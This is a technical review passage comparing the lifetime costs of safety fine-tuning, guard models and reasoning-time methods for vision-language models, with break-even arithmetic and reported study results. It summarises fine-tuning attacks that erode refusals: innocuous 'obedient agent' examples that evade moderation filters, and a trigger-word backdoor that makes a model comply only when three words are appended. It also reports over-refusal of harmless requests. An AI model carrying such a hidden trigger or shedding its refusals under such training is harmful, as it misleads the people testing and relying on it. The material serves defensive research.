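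Reinforcement learning also avoids the mismatch, because the model trains on answers it generates itself. *SafeGRPO* (2025) rewards Qwen3-VL's reasoning models for correctly labelling an input as safe or unsafe and then acting accordingly, and reports that general capability is preserved. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) also reports safety gains with no loss of helpfulness. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and steers only the first few steps of reasoning, and reports that this restores safety without reducing reasoning performance. All three claims come from the methods' developers.

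## Which costs recur after release?

A safety method that leaves a model's abilities intact can still be expensive if the developer has to keep paying for it. Whether a safety fine-tune or a guard model is cheaper over a model's life depends on traffic, label prices and how often the developer has to repeat the safety training.

### A lifetime formula

The costs add up as follows:

$$\text{lifetime cost} = D + T + N\,U + R\,c$$

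$D$ is the cost of the data, and $T$ is the cost of the first training run. $N$ is the number of later updates, and $U$ is their average cost. $R$ is the number of requests the model receives, and $c$ is the cost the method adds to each request.

Fine-tuning, preference training, adversarial training and EVA's layer edits all have a $c$ of zero. Guards and steering methods usually have a positive $c$. Preference training has a large $D$, and adversarial training multiplies the compute in $T$ and $U$. The formula compares methods only on price, leaving out delay, lost ability and the harm from successful attacks.

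### When a guard becomes dearer than a fine-tune

Take a developer who wants to protect LLaVA-1.5-7B using only free, public resources. Post-hoc training on VLGuard takes up to two A100 processor-hours, or 7,200 processor-seconds. The alternative is the half-billion-parameter LlavaGuard, which takes 0.075 seconds per image. If every request includes one image, the guard has used as much computing as the fine-tune after

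$$R^* = \frac{7{,}200}{0.075} = 96{,}000 \text{ requests}$$

A service with 100,000 requests a day would pass that break-even point on its first day. With the 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard, which takes about a third of a second per request, the break-even point is about 21,600 requests. The processor's rental price doesn't affect the break-even point, because both costs are for processor time.

The price does matter once the developer has to buy labels. The next table assumes that an A100 rents for $2 an hour, so the fine-tune costs $4 and the small guard costs about $42 per million requests. Each rerun repeats the two-hour training with the same data. The cells give the number of requests at which the guard becomes dearer:

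| Cost of 3,000 labelled examples | No reruns | 12 reruns | 1,000 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, already public | 96,000 | 1.2 million | 96 million |
| $300 (10 cents each) | 7.3 million | 8.4 million | 103 million |
| $12,000 ($4 each) | 288 million | 289 million | 384 million |

A label costs $4 if an annotator earns $30 an hour and spends eight minutes on it, which is roughly the pace of MM-RLHF's annotators on image questions with long answers. At that price, the labels cost more than everything else, and a service with 100,000 requests a day would take almost eight years to break even. A processor price of $4 an hour would halve that time. But the bottom two rows assume that the developer can download a suitable guard for free. If the guard also needs new labels, it loses most of its advantage.

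The kind of update matters as much as the number of updates. When a new kind of harm appears, the developer needs new examples whichever method it uses, so that expense is largely the same for both. When the main model changes, the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning but can keep the guard as it is. Each rerun costs only $4, so monthly reruns hardly affect the comparison, but a company that lets customers fine-tune its model could easily need a thousand, which would affect it.

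The same formula can be applied to Anthropic's published overheads, but they are percentages, so it needs an assumed compute time per request. If a request takes one processor-second, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers would use as much compute as a two-hour training run after about 30,000 requests. If its newer system adds less than 1%, that would take more than 720,000 requests. Both figures would be higher for a model the size of Claude, which would need a far longer training run than LLaVA.

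The two methods in the example also protect against different things. LlavaGuard judges only the image, so it would pass a harmful question about a harmless picture, while VLGuard trains the model to refuse such questions. A guard that reads the whole conversation would be a closer match to VLGuard, but it would probably take longer per request. If it took two seconds, roughly the time GuardReasoner-VL takes to write out its reasoning, the break-even point against free data would be 3,600 requests.

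### How later fine-tuning erodes safety

The number of reruns depends largely on how easily later training damages the model's refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested two models on 330 harmful requests before and after one pass through the Alpaca instruction dataset. The share of answers that received the worst possible score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly, another instruction dataset, did slightly less damage to both.

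LLaVA's instruction data did the most damage to Llama-2's safety. The researchers attached a CLIP image encoder to the model and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, much as a developer would when building a vision-language model. The share of answers that received the worst score rose from zero to 18.8%, about 62 of the 330 requests. The researchers used the official training settings, so careless setup does not explain the result. In a separate test with Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

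Customers who check only task scores have a reason to choose fine-tuning settings that weaken safety more. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the DataRx selection method, fine-tuned three text models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate gave better accuracy on most tasks but weakened safety more.

Screening customers' data catches only some of the samples that erode safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a 2026 study of text models, argues that harmless samples which erode safety are harder to stop than harmful ones because they can pass the filters. An attacker can exploit this. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model adopts the identity of an absolutely obedient agent and carries out innocuous instructions. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples, yet training on them raised the share of GPT-3.5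 Turbo's answers that received the worst score from zero to 87.3%.

Testing the model afterwards can also miss the damage if the tests leave out the words that trigger it. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three particular words. Its answers got the worst score on 4.2% of the plain requests and on 63.3% when the three words were added.

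For images, the clearest evidence concerns harmful training data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small open vision-language model, on harmful examples from a narrow subject. The model then behaved badly on unrelated tasks. With LoRA at rank 128, its misalignment score was 70.7 in tests that included images and 41.2 with text alone. Lower ranks did less damage. A training mixture with only 10% harmful data still weakened safety substantially. A developer who checks each customer's model with text prompts alone could therefore underestimate the damage, and adding image tests adds work to every update.

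### Building the repair into each fine-tune

One remedy is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safety examples lowered the rate of worst-scored answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 did no better. Newer methods try to make each safety example more effective, or to avoid using safety examples during the customer's fine-tuning.

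Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting and borrow remedies from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another. The most consistent was dark experience replay (DER). Before the customer's training begins, the developer stores a few harmful requests together with the safety-trained model's raw scores for each possible next token. Training then minimises

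$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\big[\| f_\theta(x) - z \|_2^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the customer's data. In the second, $z$ holds the stored scores, $f_\theta(x)$ holds the current model's scores for the same request, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the safety-trained model scored "Sorry" at 5 and "Sure" at 1, and the customer's training has moved them to 3 and 4. The penalty is $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$, and training pushes both scores back toward their stored values. A written refusal specifies only which word to produce, whereas the stored scores also record how much higher the safety-trained model scored that word than the alternatives.

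Alssum and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film reviews or code. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics raised the average attack success rate to 66.0%. Fine-tuning with dark experience replay (DER) kept the rate to 0.5% using 250 stored examples, equal to 5% of the size of the fine-tuning dataset. On code, the rate was 46.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with DER.

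The researchers also replaced a tenth of the customer's data with harmful examples. Attacks on the mathematics model succeeded 76.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3% of the time with DER. Cutting the stored set to 50 examples raised the DER rate only to 3.5%. Over-refusal was the larger drawback. The DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model, which refused almost no requests of any kind.

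Learning without forgetting, another of the methods they tested, needs no safety examples during the customer's training. It penalises changes to the model's internal signals on the customer's own data. With a tenth of the data harmful, it allowed 2.7% of attacks and refused only 3.0% of harmless requests. With a fifth harmful, its attack success rate rose to 55.6%, while DER's rose only to 3.5%. A company that trusts its customers might prefer learning without forgetting because it refuses fewer harmless requests than DER, but a public fine-tuning service could not safely rely on it.

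Adaptive regularisation tightens the training only when the data looks risky. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, combine the customer's loss with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,s_t$$

The signal $s_t$ runs from 0 for safe data to 1 for harmful data. The penalty's weight rises from 10% for a harmless batch to 90% for a clearly harmful one. The signal comes either from a linear probe on the original model's activations or from a 20-billion-parameter model that judges the answers. The probe needs its own labelled data, so Goel and colleagues built a set of 11,332 safe and harmful examples.

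Training needs little extra computation. It took no longer than ordinary fine-tuning with the probe, and 17.5% longer with the judge. Keeping a copy of the original model in memory doubled peak memory, but storing its outputs in advance cut the increase to 25% with the probe and 5% with the judge.

Storing these scores could become a problem with images. Goel and colleagues estimate that the scores for 300 text examples of 2,048 tokens each need about 74 gigabytes. At the same precision, LLaVA's 576 image positions would add roughly 74 megabytes per picture, or about 370 gigabytes for 5,000 pictures. The penalty uses only the scores for the answers, so storing only those would avoid most of the added storage.

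When harmful examples made up between 1% and 9% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, attacks succeeded at least 62% of the time after plain fine-tuning and at most 9% with adaptive regularisation. The method did less well on entirely harmless data. Phi-3.5-mini originally complied with 1.4% of harmful requests, which rose to 29.0% after plain fine-tuning on mathematics and 19.0% with adaptive regularisation. This is probably a limit of the design, since the probe classifies mathematics problems as safe and the penalty stays near its minimum while refusals weaken.

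It is also unclear how much adapting the penalty helps when all the data is harmful. In that test, a fixed penalty weight of 0.9 left attack success at 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, almost the same as the adaptive version. The case for adapting therefore depends on mixed data, where a heavy fixed penalty would also hinder the model from learning what the customer wants.

DataRx changes which safety examples go into the mixture and leaves the training method alone. All three projects fine-tuned models on the same mathematics dataset, GSM8K, which allows a rough comparison:

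| Method and model | Safety data | Attack success: ordinary tuning | With repair | Task accuracy: ordinary tuning | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER, Llama-2-7B | 250 stored examples | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8% | 22.0% |
| Adaptive regularisation, Llama 3.1 8B | 11,332 to train the probe | 12.3% | 2.7% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| DataRx, Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | About 72, plus 200 for scoring | 31.0% | 18.7% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
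| DataRx, Llama 3 8B, Aegis | About 72, plus 200 for scoring | 31.0% | 0.9% | 66.2% | 66.5% |

The table cannot be used to rank the methods because the models, training settings and judges differ. It does show that a few dozen good examples can be enough, and that DataRx depends more on the source dataset than on anything else in the table.

The attack success rate also depended on the task the customer trained the model on. With Aegis, it was about 1% for five of the seven tasks but 15.0% for code. DataRx also could not make a model safe if it was unsafe to begin with. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B complied with 65.5% of one set of harmful test requests. After task training with DataRx, attacks still succeeded 62.4% of the time on average with BeaverTails and 30.0% with Aegis.

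These repairs reduce upkeep costs for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself. Suppose a customer's run takes 10 processor-hours and the safety examples add 5% to it. At the assumed rental price, they add $1, compared with $4 for a separate safety run afterwards. With 1,000 customers and free data, the guard would become more expensive than the repairs after about 24 million requests, instead of 96 million with separate runs. If a developer publishes the weights, however, each customer must decide whether to add the repair.

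All three methods were developed and tested on text-only models. A vision-language version would need stored requests that include images, and Gulati and Raval's results suggest it would have to withstand more damage than text-only tests show.

### EcoAlign: safety, usefulness and running cost in one score

*EcoAlign* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats the trade-off as a problem of using a limited budget well. Its method searches for the best line of reasoning on every request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model first captions the image and rates its risk. It then builds a graph of reasoning steps, each of which can add a thought, examine part of the image or merge two similar steps. The model rates each step for safety, from −1 to 1, and for usefulness, while the system counts the tokens used. The system discards any step with a negative safety score.

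Each complete path $P$ through the graph gets a single score:

$$\Gamma(P) = \frac{S(P)\,U(P)}{C(P)}, \qquad C(P) \leq B$$

$U$ is the total usefulness of the steps, $C$ is their total cost and $B$ is the budget. $S$ is the safety of the least safe step. Cheng and colleagues chose the minimum because models sometimes give harmful instructions before ending with responsible advice. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for safety, the average is 0.63, but the path's safety is 0.1. When EcoAlign judged paths by their last step instead, Qwen-VL-Max's safety score fell from 0.93 to 0.85.

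To choose the next step, the system estimates the value of later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones. It looks less far ahead as the budget runs down. Without the cost term $C$ in the score, the average cost on GPT-4o rose almost fourfold, safety did not improve, and the score for reading text in images fell from 86.0 to 76.1.

Combining everything into one score also means that EcoAlign can choose a less safe path because it is more useful or uses fewer tokens. For example, a path with a safety of 0.9 and a usefulness of 2 that uses 400 tokens would score 0.0045. A path with a safety of 0.5 and a usefulness of 3 that uses 300 tokens would score 0.0050, so EcoAlign would pick it instead. A developer who wanted a higher minimum for safety would have to set it separately, as Ji and colleagues did with their safety limit. The model also assigns the safety scores itself, so a danger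 it fails to detect will not lower them.

The results for GPT-4o show what the search achieves and what it costs. VLM-Guard here is a two-stage guard that filters or rewrites requests and answers, MathVista tests visual mathematics, and higher scores are better:

| Method | MM-SafetyBench | SIUO | MathVista | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 55.2 | 51.8 | 73.1 | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69.1 | 72.6 | 86.8 | 104.3 |
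| VLM-Guard | 88.4 | 74.0 | 69.7 | 3.1 |
| EcoAlign | 96.5 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 21.2 |

Cheng and colleagues report that EcoAlign achieves its results with less computation, which is true compared with step-by-step reasoning but not with VLM-Guard. Across the five models they tested, step-by-step reasoning used 87 to 134 times as much computation as the unaided model, EcoAlign 13 to 39 times as much, and VLM-Guard 1.4 to 3.1 times as much. Some of EcoAlign's extra computation improves ordinary answers, whereas VLM-Guard made them slightly worse. GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own.

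EcoAlign optimises only $c$ in the lifetime formula. A developer who has not yet chosen a method can still avoid training, which Cheng and colleagues dismiss as a massive sunk cost. That cost need not be massive, since VLGuard's training run took only two hours. If an ordinary answer takes one processor-second and cost is proportional to processor time, EcoAlign would use as much processor time as that run within about 190 to 620 requests. EcoAlign makes more sense for occasional difficult requests, where the extra reasoning also improves the answer, than as protection for every request.
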